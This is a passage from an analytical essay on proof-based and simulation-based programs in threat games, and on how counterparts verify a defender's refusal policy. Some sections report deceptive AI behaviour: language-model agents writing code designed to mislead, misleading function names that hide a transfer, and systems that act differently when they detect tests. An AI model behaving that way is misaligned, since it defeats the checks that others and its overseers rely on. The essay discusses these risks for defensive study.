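CooperateBot fails the second check, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and no program can exploit it. The second check involves DefectBot because PrudentBot needs to consider how its opponent treats some third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program decides only by what it can prove about the opponent's behaviour towards itself, and PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot, then it cooperates with CooperateBot too.

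PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to prove, for example, that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can easily prove that DefectBot defects, but an inconsistent system proves everything, so if PA were inconsistent it would also prove that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would find that proof and cooperate. PrudentBot has to rule this out, and it can't do so in PA because PA can't prove its own consistency, but in PA+1 the proof that FairBot defects takes only a few lines.

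If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it would no longer cooperate even with itself, which is easy to overlook. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a forum post, proposes another way to write FairBot. Its author says in the comments that they were surprised to need a consistency assumption just to show that the new program defects against DefectBot.

More generally, a formal system can often prove that a search succeeds by exhibiting what the search finds, but to prove that a search through its own proofs fails, it would have to prove its own consistency.

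### Proof-based threats and refusals

Barasz and colleagues study the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the application to threats that follows is worked out here with their tools. As before, the rival chooses between a binding threat and no threat, and the defender chooses between conceding and refusing. Each side could send either of two proof-based programs, which differ in what they do when they find no proof:

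```
Defender that refuses by default:
    if PA proves that the rival threatens, concede
    otherwise, refuse

Defender that concedes by default:
    if PA proves that the rival makes no threat, refuse
    otherwise, concede

Rival that is peaceful by default:
    if PA proves that the defender concedes, threaten
    otherwise, make no threat

Rival that threatens by default:
    if PA proves that the defender refuses, make no threat
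    otherwise, threaten
```

Let A be "the defender concedes" and B be "the rival threatens".

Suppose first that the defender refuses by default and the rival is peaceful by default. This combination is unsafe, even though neither program does anything harmful unless it has a proof. The code gives □B → A and □A → B, which has the same form as the first line of the FairBot proof. The remaining lines follow as before, so PA proves both A and B. The rival makes the threat, and the defender concedes and loses 1,000.

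A defender that concedes by default and a rival that threatens by default both get 0 when paired, although the pairing looks much more dangerous. Their code gives □(not B) → not A and □(not A) → not B. The same argument then proves that the rival makes no threat and that the defender would refuse one.

If the defender refuses by default and the rival threatens by default, Löb's theorem no longer helps. The rival holds back only if it can prove that the defender will refuse. The defender refuses only if PA has no proof of a threat, so a proof of refusal would also prove that PA is consistent, which is impossible. The rival finds no proof and makes the threat. The defender concedes only if it can prove that the rival will threaten. The rival threatens only if PA has no proof of refusal, so the defender finds no proof either and refuses. The rival then destroys the 10,000.

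If the defender concedes by default and the rival is peaceful by default, both searches fail for the same reason. The rival therefore makes no threat, even though the defender would have conceded to one.

Finally, suppose the defender always refuses. The proof of this is short, because the program returns "refuse" whatever its input. A rival that threatens by default finds the proof and makes no threat. A rival that is peaceful by default looks for a proof that the defender concedes. It doesn't find one, because PA doesn't prove false statements, so it makes no threat either. A rival that always threatens is not deterred, and it destroys the 10,000.

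The table also shows that both proof-based defenders concede to a rival that always threatens, one because it finds a proof of the threat and the other because it finds no proof of peace.

| | Rival is peaceful by default | Rival threatens by default | Rival always threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender refuses by default** | Defender concedes | Rival destroys the 10,000 | Defender concedes |
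| **Defender concedes by default** | No threat | No threat | Defender concedes |
| **Defender always refuses** | No threat | No threat | Rival destroys the 10,000 |

### Defaults and unconditional rules

A program's default is a poor guide to what it will do. The defender that refuses by default is harmed in every match in the table. The outcome depends on the combination of the two programs' defaults. If each program looks for a proof that the other will depart from its default, both find one, by Löb's theorem, and both depart. If each looks for a proof that the other will keep to its default, neither finds one, and both keep to theirs.

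If the rival's program were already fixed, conceding by default would be the defender's best choice. Against the two proof-based rivals, it does as well as always refusing. Against a rival that always threatens, it loses 1,000, while always refusing loses 10,000. But a rival that reads the defender's program before choosing its own can collect 1,000 from either proof-based defender by always threatening, and it gains nothing by threatening a defender that always refuses.

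A rival with a stronger formal system doesn't even have to commit to always threatening. If the rival that is peaceful by default searches in PA+1 instead of PA, it can prove that the search of a defender that concedes by default will fail, and therefore that this defender will concede. It then makes the threat and gets 1,000. It can also extort the defender that refuses by default, as it could before. But it still can't extort a defender that always refuses, since no sound system can prove that this defender concedes.

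(In one match the stronger system prevents harm. A rival that threatens by default can use PA+1 to prove that the defender that refuses by default will refuse, so it makes no threat.)

*Modal Chicken*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies proof-based programs to a similar game. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. A driver who swerves alone loses face, and if neither swerves, both die. NerveBot never swerves, and CarefulBot swerves if it can prove that the other driver won't. CarefulBot therefore swerves against NerveBot, just as a rival that can prove the defender will refuse gives up its threat. Two NerveBots crash, which corresponds to a defender that always refuses facing a rival that always threatens.

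A commenter on *Modal Chicken* thought that CarefulBot didn't deserve its name and suggested that it swerve unless it can prove that the other driver will. Another argued that when two of these more cautious programs meet, the one with the stronger proof system drives straight. The extorter that uses PA+1 wins in the same way, by proving that its opponent will give in.

### Proofs of limited length

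Real programs have to stop searching at some point. Critch and colleagues use the name DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", for a FairBot with a limited search. DUPOC(*k*) looks for a proof of at most *k* characters that the other program cooperates with it. Its mirror image is CUPOD(*k*), "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection".

Each of the four proof-based programs in the threat game is an instance of one of these two programs. Here C stands for conceding or threatening, and D stands for refusing or making no threat. The defender that refuses by default and the rival that is peaceful by default are both DUPOC, because each does D unless it can prove that the other does C. The defender that concedes by default and the rival that threatens by default are both CUPOD.

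The limit can change the outcome even against a very simple program. In one of Critch and colleagues' examples, CUPOD(10) plays against DefectBot. The proof that DefectBot defects is easy but longer than ten characters, so CUPOD(10) doesn't find it and cooperates. With a limit of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds a proof and defects. The equivalent in the threat game is a rival that threatens by default, facing a defender that always refuses. With the ten-character limit, the rival can't prove that the defender will refuse, so it threatens, is refused and destroys the 10,000. With the billion-character limit, it finds the proof and makes no threat.

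A rival is easier to deter if it is peaceful by default and threatens only when it finds a proof that the defender will concede. Duclaux and colleagues prove that DUPOC defects against DefectBot whatever the limit on proof length, because there is no proof of the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. For the same reason, this kind of rival never threatens a defender that always refuses, however little it searches.

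When both programs search for proofs, the result depends on a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* provides. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the limit *k*, and write □ₖ*p*(*k*) for "*p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters". If the formal system can prove that □ₖ*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for every *k*, then it also proves *p*(*k*) itself for every *k* above some threshold. So two copies of DUPOC cooperate and two copies of CUPOD defect once *k* is large enough. A further theorem covers pairs of different programs with different limits, which is closer to the situation of a defender and a rival. It requires each program to cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and each program's limit to be large enough relative to the length of the other's code.

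If the search limit is below the threshold, these searches fail and both programs keep to their defaults. The defender that refuses by default is then safe from the rival that is peaceful by default, but above the threshold it concedes to that rival. When the defender concedes by default and the rival threatens by default, raising the limit above the threshold turns extortion into peace. Levine lists the size of the threshold as an open problem, so two parties that send such programs could find it hard to tell in advance which outcome they will get.

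Searching is also slow. If a program tries every string in alphabetical order, the time it needs grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But the theorems hold for any search order, and Critch and colleagues point out that if the first string a program tries is the right proof, it finishes in a fraction of a second. A defender can therefore send the rival a proof along with its code, so that the rival only has to check the proof. The rival doesn't need to trust the defender, because an invalid proof would fail the check.

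The proof can also establish a probability instead of a certainty. Critch and colleagues describe a variant of DUPOC that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that the other program cooperates with probability at least *q*. Two such programs with *q* = 0.9 both cooperate at least 80% of the time. In the running example, a proof that the defender refuses with a probability above two thirds would deter the rival.

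### Machine-checked results on failed searches

In 2022, Critch and colleagues conjectured that if DUPOC and CUPOD play each other with a large enough limit, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. They noted that a symmetry argument for this conclusion has a gap. Exchanging C and D turns each program into the other, so the argument is that they should do opposite things. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects, so it would have to be the one that defects. The gap is that exchanging the letters in the two programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker.

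Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap in 2026 by building a formal system in which the exchange works everywhere. It is PA with a symbol for each action and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the searches of DUPOC and CUPOD either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would have a proof that CUPOD cooperates, yet CUPOD would defect, which is impossible in a sound system. Both searches must therefore fail, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. This result holds for every limit that the two programs share.

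In the threat game, when the defender refuses by default and the rival threatens by default, the rival destroys the 10,000, and raising both limits equally doesn't prevent it. When the defender concedes by default and the rival is peaceful by default, there is no threat.

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted program called the kernel verifies every step of a proof. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, and readers don't have to trust the agents, because the kernel would reject a faulty proof. A defender could likewise have an AI system write a long proof that the defender refuses threats, and the rival could check it with a kernel of its own choice.

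The Lean work also shows how hard it is to prove that a search has failed. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program called AntiBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that it will defect, and otherwise defects. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so a sound system has no such proof. AntiBot therefore defects, but proving this takes more than *k* characters. A longer proof exists, for example one that checks every candidate of at most *k* characters, but nobody knows in general how much longer such proofs need to be.

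Because of this, the outcomes of 9 of the 78 pairings in their main table of programs remain open. They also built a PrudentBot with a length limit, but whether it cooperates with itself depends on the same kind of question. One of the open pairings involves a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. It searches for a proof that the other program is CUPOD, although it could compare texts instead. The search fails against DUPOC, so the program cooperates, but it is unknown whether DUPOC can prove within its own limit that the program will cooperate.

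A defender can have the same difficulty. Suppose it refuses everyone except parties that it can prove have settled with it. It will refuse the rival, but only after its search for a proof fails, and the rival may not be able to prove in time that the search will fail. If the rival threatens by default, the defender could lose 10,000. Checking a list of names in a fixed number of steps would be safer.

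Critch and colleagues described a rule about consequences: a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". Duclaux and colleagues also proved that with a large enough limit this program defects against every program, including CooperateBot, with which Critch and colleagues had thought it would cooperate.

The same thing happens to a defender that concedes if it can prove "if I refuse, the rival will destroy the 10,000". In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false. A proof that the defender concedes would therefore also prove that the rival will destroy the 10,000 if the defender refuses, and this would make the defender concede. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the defender does concede, even to a rival that would never carry out a threat. If the rule were instead to refuse on proof of "if I concede, I will lose 1,000", the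 defender would always refuse. Neither rule responds to what the rival would actually do, though both look like sensible ways to weigh consequences.

### Code that is easy to prove things about

No procedure can work out what every possible program will do. Suppose a checker could take any program and always stop with a correct answer about whether that program concedes. Someone could then write a defender that runs the checker on its own source code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about this defender, so no such checker can exist.

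A stronger formal system doesn't remove the problem. One can add to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, then an axiom that the new system is consistent, and so on. Barasz and colleagues note that it is still easy to write down agents, as mathematical formulas, whose choice can't be proved in any of these systems.

But the rival only has to understand one program, and the defender's developers can write that program so that the proof is easy. They have good reason to, because a rival that threatens by default will carry on threatening unless it can prove that the program will refuse. Critch and colleagues make a similar point about DUPOC, which cooperates only with programs whose cooperation it can verify. It won't cooperate with a cooperative program whose "spaghetti code" makes that impossible to verify.

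A program containing only `return refuse` is easy to check, but a useful defender also has to trade, answer warnings and recognise threats. One way to keep the proof short is to put the refusal in a small, separate module that controls everything the defender could hand over. If another part of the system marks a message as a threat, the module blocks any transfer in response, and no other code can make one. The rival could then prove, without analysing the rest of the system, that the defender never hands anything over in response to a message it has marked as a threat.

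Such a proof wouldn't show which messages the defender marks as threats. If a few lines of code make that decision, the rival can include them in the proof. But in practice a large neural network would probably make it, and Duclaux and colleagues say that much work remains to get from their toy programs to such networks. A rival could have a correct proof that the defender refuses every threat it recognises and still expect a carefully worded demand to succeed.

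## Letting the rival run the program or have a language model read it

The rival can't prove much about a large neural network, but if the defender hands over its code and weights, the rival can run a copy on the threat it has in mind and see whether the copy refuses. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* recommends simulation because it works even on programs that are too opaque to reason about. Duclaux and colleagues describe simulation and proof as closely related, since a run that finishes proves what the program does with that input.

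The rival could also give the code to a language model and ask what the code does. The model can read parts that a test run never reaches, but it can misread them.

### Programs that simulate each other

Simulation is simple if only one side does it. A defender that always refuses never runs the rival's program, so the rival's simulation of the defender immediately returns "refuse".

Suppose both programs simulate each other. The rival's program runs the defender's program and threatens if the defender's program concedes, while the defender's program runs the rival's program and concedes if the rival's program threatens. The rival's program starts the defender's program, which starts the rival's program, which starts the defender's program again. No run finishes, so neither side acts. Oesterheld explained to Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that the loop disappears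 if one side submits its program first and the other writes a program that doesn't simulate in return.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a remedy that works when both programs simulate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player submits this program, where ε is a small probability:

```
with probability ε, cooperate
otherwise, run the other program against this one and copy its action
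```

Researchers call it ε-grounded because the outright action ends the chain of simulations. If both players use ε = 0.05, each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain and a 95% chance of starting another simulation. On average there are 1/ε = 20 runs: the original and 19 simulations. But nearly 5% of chains need at least 60 simulations, and about one in 170 needs at least 100.

The last run in the chain cooperates outright, the run that started it copies that move, and so on back to the first run, so both players cooperate every time. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who switches to a program that always defects gets 3 when the other program cooperates outright and 1 otherwise. That averages 1.10, compared with 2 for cooperating.

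Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Cooperating outright corresponds to the first round, and each simulation to looking one round back. The same method turns other repeated-game strategies into programs if they depend only on the opponent's last move. The programmer chooses an outright action and a rule for reacting to the simulation's result.

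### Mixing simulation with proof

Two parties that develop their programs separately may choose different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that in the Prisoner's Dilemma this often does no harm. For example, Oesterheld's simulating program and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. If FairBot cooperates, so does Oesterheld's program, whether it cooperates outright or copies FairBot. A proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates would therefore make both programs cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

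PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that it can prove will defect against DefectBot. With ε = 0.05, the simulating program cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time, so PrudentBot needs a small change. The two cooperate if PrudentBot accepts a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with at least 95% probability. The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself does not reach mutual cooperation with any of these programs.

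### Simulation in the threat game

None of this work deals with threats, but the method carries over. A rival that simulates could use this program:

```
with probability ε, make no threat
otherwise, run the defender's program against this one:
    if it concedes, threaten
    if it refuses, make no threat
```

A more aggressive version would threaten outright with probability ε and be otherwise the same. The defender could simulate as well, by refusing outright with probability ε and otherwise conceding if its simulation of the rival threatens. With ε = 0.05, the outcomes are:

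| | Rival's outright action is no threat | Rival's outright action is a threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender always refuses** | No threat | 5% chance that the rival destroys the 10,000 |
| **Defender refuses unless it can prove there will be a threat** | No threat | Defender concedes |
| **Defender concedes unless it can prove there will be no threat** | No threat | Defender concedes |
| **Defender simulates** | No threat | 26% chance that the rival destroys the 10,000, 25% chance that the defender concedes |

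The rival takes its outright action only one time in twenty, but that action largely determines the outcome. If it is a threat, the argument that makes FairBot cooperate also makes the defender that refuses by default concede and lose 1,000.

The result is worse when both sides simulate and their outright actions conflict. A chain that ends with the rival's outright threat leads to a threat and a concession, while one that ends with the defender's outright refusal leads to peace. But each program runs its own chain with its own random numbers, so about a quarter of the time the rival's chain ends in a threat and the defender's ends in a refusal.

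The simulating defender is also easy to extort. A rival that always threatens gets 1,000 from it with probability 0.95 and loses 500 with probability 0.05, for an average gain of 925. Copying works in the Prisoner's Dilemma because defection punishes a defector, but conceding to a threat rewards the rival that made it. A defender that wants to deter threats therefore has to refuse them. If it refuses whatever its simulation shows, the simulation adds nothing to the refusal. Simulation is still useful to the rival, which needs to check that the defender will refuse.

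A defender that can be simulated has an extra reason to refuse. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* designs its programs so that a simulated copy can't tell that it is in a simulation. When a defender receives what looks like a binding threat, refusing saves 1,000 if the rival is only running a test, because it prevents the real threat, but costs 9,000 more than conceding if the threat is real. A defender that judged each threat separately would therefore refuse only if it were more than 90% sure that it was in a test. A rival that knew this would make its real threats hard to mistake for tests, so the defender is better off with a policy that doesn't depend on whether it thinks it is in a test.

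### More than two players

With three players, Oesterheld's program may never stop. If a defender, a rival and a third party each act immediately with probability ε = 0.05 and otherwise simulate both of the others, each run starts 1.9 new runs on average, and the tenth level has about 600 runs on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that the whole process finishes with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), about 5% here.

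The paper, by Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, solves this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts without running any programs. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on the same list with some numbers removed from the front. Every simulated program then gets a lower count than the program that started it, so the process has to end. The number of runs still grows exponentially with the count, but most are repeats, which a program can avoid by storing its results.

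These programs can also use the whole history of simulated moves instead of only the last one. Cooper and colleagues prove that, with a shared list of random numbers, these programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than its minimax value. This is nearly everything that Tennenholtz's text-matching programs can do, including outcomes that need a shared lottery. Like text matching, simulation therefore does not determine whether the threat game ends in peace or extortion.

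Without shared random numbers, simulation can sustain fewer outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. Each gets 10 if all cooperate, but a pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third one does. A pirate could use a private random number to defect three quarters of the time. The other two would each detect this in some of their simulations, but independently, so they would often fail to hire lawyers at the same time. The defector would average more than 10 pieces. The paper proves that programs cannot sustain full cooperation here if they use each other's code only by running it.

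A group of defenders that planned to punish a rival together could have the same problem, but a single defender that always refuses doesn't, because its policy requires no coordination.

Another of the paper's examples is closer to a refusal. One player can keep $3 or send it to a second player, which doubles it to $6. The second player then keeps it all or returns $4. The ε-grounded programs can't sustain the fair outcome without shared random numbers, but a simpler pair can. The second player's program just returns "fair". The first player's program runs that program twice, with separate random numbers, and sends the money only if it returns "fair" both times.

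Running the program twice is necessary because a single test would make occasional greed pay better than fairness. A second player who was greedy 10% of the time would pass one test 90% of the time and average $2.16, compared with $2 for always being fair. With two tests, the average falls to $1.94. Similarly, the defender can submit a program that refuses to concede, and the rival can run that program as often as it likes.

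### How many runs the rival needs

In the running example, the rival makes no threat if it is more than two thirds sure of a refusal. A defender that refused less than two thirds of the time would have less than a 4% chance of refusing in eight separate runs in a row. Eight refusals are therefore fairly strong evidence, provided the copy behaves like the original.

A rival that relies on one run can make a damaging mistake. Suppose the defender concedes at random 5% of the time. A rival that uses the simulating program above will sometimes see a concession and make the threat, and the real defender will then probably refuse. This happens about 4.5% of the time, so the defender's average loss is about 450. A defender that refuses 95% of the time is safe only if the rival runs the program enough times, even though that policy ought to deter the rival easily.

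Language models may have less of this randomness than expected. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested models in matching pennies, a game that rewards unpredictability. Without a tool for generating random numbers, the models nearly always played the same action, and when the researchers told them what probabilities to use, they usually chose the more likely action. This consistency suits a defender that intends to refuse every time, but it would be a problem for a model instructed to follow Oesterheld's rule. If the model almost never took the 5% option, it would keep simulating and the endless loop would return.

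The rival's check can also run out of time. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, notes that a program with a limited computing budget can time out against an ε-grounded opponent, and that any method of checking an opponent can time out too. If the rival threatens whenever its check is unfinished, it will threaten a slow defender even if that defender would have refused. The defender should therefore decide quickly and without simulating anyone.

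### Language models that read code

A language model can read a rival's program from its text alone, without the working copy and choice of tests that simulation requires. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that another agent cannot interpret a neural network's parameters. It writes each agent's policy as ordinary source code and has a language model interpret the code approximately, instead of proving things about it.

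In Lin and colleagues' method, the language model reads the opponent's code and writes a program that does well against it. It then revises the program using the score from the game and the results of tests that check whether the code runs. The agents take turns, each improving its program while the others' programs stay fixed. Lin and colleagues report that this solved several simple coordination games and a task in which agents on a grid must collect food together.

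In these games all the agents gain from coordinating. In the threat game, the outcome of the same procedure could depend on whose program is fixed. A rival improving its program against a defender that always refuses learns to make no threat, but a defender improving its program against a rival that always threatens learns to concede, so a refusal policy would have to be excluded from this kind of optimisation.

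In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured how well language models predict what a program will do. They took 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to find the correct answers.

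They removed all comments so that the models couldn't rely on a programmer's description. In a masked version they also replaced the strategy names with neutral ones, and in an obfuscated version they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The table gives the share of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Original names | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
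| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Reasoning step by step helped the models a lot. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. All of these models are now well behind the best ones, so a rival's model could probably score higher today.

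A more recent experiment uses plain English instead of code. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) wrote nine strategies for a game in which one player decides whether to share a sum of money with another. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both players' strategies and applied the decider's strategy. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, judged the same 81 pairings and agreed with the first model on 97.5% and 96.3% of them, respectively.

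The few disagreements were all about borderline cases, such as whether a strategy that shares too readily counts as supporting selfish players. Readers who agree can still share a mistake, but "I refuse all threats" is much easier to interpret than those cases. As Glass points out, a reader that understands prose can handle a reworded strategy, which text matching can't, and it doesn't need to find a proof, though it sometimes misreads the strategy.

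A language model reading a circular rule also has to pick among the outcomes the rule allows. One of Glass's strategies shares with those who would share with it. When two such strategies meet, it is logically consistent for both players to share or for both to take. The model picked sharing because the strategy was cooperative in spirit. This is risky for a defender whose written policy is "refuse if and only if the rival would back down". The rival's model might interpret the policy as leading to a concession while the defender's own model interprets it as leading to a refusal, and the rival would then carry out the threat.

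### How accurate the reader has to be

Suppose again that the rival starts with a credence of 20% that the defender would refuse, and that its reader is wrong with probability *e*, whichever kind of defender it is reading. If the reader reports a refusal, the rival's credence becomes

0.2(1 − *e*) / (0.2(1 − *e*) + 0.8*e*).

This is above two thirds only if *e* is below one in nine, or about 11%. An error rate of 12%, based on o4-mini's score of 88% on the masked programs, would raise the rival's credence to about 65%, just too low to deter it. An error rate of 2.5%, which is how often GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the first model in Glass's experiment, would raise it to about 91%.

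The limit depends on how sceptical the rival is at first and on the size of the demand. For example, a demand for 5,000 raises the threshold to about 91%.

| Rival's initial credence in a refusal | Highest error rate that still deters a demand for 1,000 | Highest error rate that still deters a demand for 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |

The defender also loses when the reader mistakes a real refusal for a concession. The rival then makes a binding threat, the defender refuses, and the rival destroys the 10,000. If the reader makes this error 2.5% of the time, the defender loses 250 on average, compared with 1,000 from always paying. A refusal policy can therefore be worthwhile even with an imperfect reader, though the people the defender protects still face a 2.5% risk of losing everything.

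Using several readers helps if their mistakes are independent. If two readers are each wrong 12% of the time and both report that the program refuses threats, the rival's credence that it does would rise from 20% to about 93%. But if something in the code misleads both readers, the second adds nothing.

### Code that looks like a refusal

The programs in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test came from a public library, and nobody wrote them to fool a reader. A defender that would secretly concede has a reason to write misleading code. If such code fooled o4-mini half the time, the model's report that the defender will refuse would raise the rival's credence in a refusal only from 20% to about 31%, even if the model did well on honest programs.

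The names in the code are an obvious place to mislead. Consider this function:

```
def refuse_threat(message):
    record_incident(message)
    return "refuse"
```

If `record_incident` transfers whatever the message demands, the defender concedes and then returns the word "refuse", even though its code appears only to record the incident and refuse.

In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested how much names influence language models by renaming functions and variables without changing what the programs did. The new names were either neutral placeholders or names from an unrelated program. The models, older ones such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, generally did worse with placeholders and worse still with misleading names, and they often described the program that the names suggested. Special prompts and further training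 did not remove the problem. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found that misleading names led reasoning models to make more errors with high confidence, which is especially bad for a rival that bases its decision on the model's confidence.

A rival can protect itself by replacing every name in the code with a meaningless one before its model reads it. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test, this lowered o4-mini's score by less than four percentage points. Deleting the comments is sensible too, since anyone can write a comment saying that the program never gives in. Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament in which entrants checked an opponent's code for a particular word, and recalled that the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

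Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also studied what language models do when they write the programs themselves. Agents based on the model Kimi K2 played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players on a grid can collect their own coins or take each other's. Each match had ten stages. Before every stage after the first, an agent could read its opponent's previous program and write a new one. Some agents were told to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

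The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponents' tricks, and sometimes copied an opponent's program. In GPT-4o's classification of the programs, the deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code that seemed designed to mislead. Yet they didn't score much better than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types spread, both cooperative and deceptive agents could take over a population in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while agents that simply maximised their score took over in the Coin Game.

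These results are mildly encouraging, but they come from repeated games, where an opponent who falls for a trick can respond in the next stage. In the threat game, an AI that is pretending it won't concede has to fool the rival only once, before the rival decides whether to threaten.

Running the code is a good way to catch a misreading of it. The rival only needs to know how the defender treats the threat the rival plans to make, not every possible threat. If it runs the function above with that threat, it will see the transfer go out, even if the names in the code are misleading.

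But a working copy also lets the rival look for weaknesses. Suppose the defender is a language model that refuses threats but mistakenly gives in to one wording in a thousand. A rival that tries 1,000 wordings has about a 63% chance of finding one that works. With only eight tries, the chance is below 1%, and eight refusals would still be fairly strong evidence that the defender usually refuses. A defender might therefore prefer to answer a few test messages on its own computers instead of handing over a copy. The rival would then have to trust that the same program will answer both the tests and the real threat.

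## Showing that the disclosed program is the one that will act

The rival can test the disclosed program, or prove that it refuses threats, and still not know what the defender's computers will do when a threat arrives. The defender might be running a different program that concedes, or its operators might pay the 1,000 by hand. The defender could also replace the disclosed program after the inspection, which *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists among the known difficulties with using source code as a commitment.

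A defender that would secretly concede can disclose the same threat-refusing program as one that would really refuse. The file alone is therefore hardly better evidence than an announcement. To prove that the disclosed program is the one that will act, the defender has to add something that a pretender couldn't produce.

### From a policy statement to a running program

The table lists what a defender could disclose, from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

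| What the defender discloses | What the rival learns | What could still lead to a concession |
|---|---|---|
| A policy statement | How the developers want the defender to behave | Training that didn't produce this behaviour, or a new policy |
| Answers to test messages | How some system answered those messages | Different behaviour when the threat is real |
| The weights | What the model does with any message the rival tries | Messages the rival didn't try, or different weights on the defender's machines |
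| Source code with a proof of refusal | What the code does with every message the proof covers | Different code on the defender's machines |
| Evidence that this code is running | Which program is running now | Later changes, or another way to hand things over |

AI companies already publish policy statements. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe in *Claude's Constitution* how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave. They write that training is difficult, that the models might not always live up to the document, and that the document is likely to change in important ways. OpenAI's comparable document is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI updated it in October 2026.

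Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. But judgement is harder to predict, and if the rival expects the defender to weigh each case, it can make a threat so large that conceding looks wise. Askell and colleagues do favour clear rules where mistakes would be very serious, or where a lack of firm commitments would give others a reason to manipulate the model, and both conditions seem to hold for threats.

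Tests are better evidence than a statement because they involve actual behaviour. However, Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests deter cheating only if the system can't tell them from real threats. A real threat might come with visible preparations, such as the rival moving explosives to a dam, so a system that follows the news could refuse every test message and concede only once the explosives are in place. AI models that notice when they are being evaluated raise the same concern.

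### Programs that look the same to the rival

Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial disclosure covers all of these cases. In the ordinary program game, each program receives the other's exact code. In their version, it receives a belief, which assigns a probability to each program the other player might have submitted.

Let Σ be the finite set of programs that the players can choose from, which both of them know. A transparency map τᵢ turns each program π in Σ into a probability distribution over Σ. This is the belief that player *i*'s program receives if the other player submits π. If the players submit π₁ and π₂, player *i* receives

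*u*ᵢ(run(π₁‖τ₁(π₂)), run(π₂‖τ₂(π₁))).

Under full transparency, each player assigns probability 1 to the other's true program. With no transparency, a player's belief is the same whatever program the other submits, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the ordinary game. With partial transparency, a rival might know only that the defender runs one of four models from the same family, and assign each a probability of 25%, whichever one is actually running.

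A player has undetectable deviations if it can change what its program does without changing what the other player sees. More exactly, take any program π that player *i* might submit, any belief μ that its program might receive, and any action *x*. Player *i* has undetectable deviations if Σ always contains a program ρ with two properties:

- τⱼ(ρ) = τⱼ(π), so the other player *j* receives the same belief as before.
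- run(ρ‖μ) = *x*, so ρ takes action *x*.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that disclosure adds no outcomes if both players can deviate without being detected. Leaving aside players who choose their programs at random, the outcomes of program equilibria are then exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game, which are the pairs of definite actions where neither player gains by switching alone.

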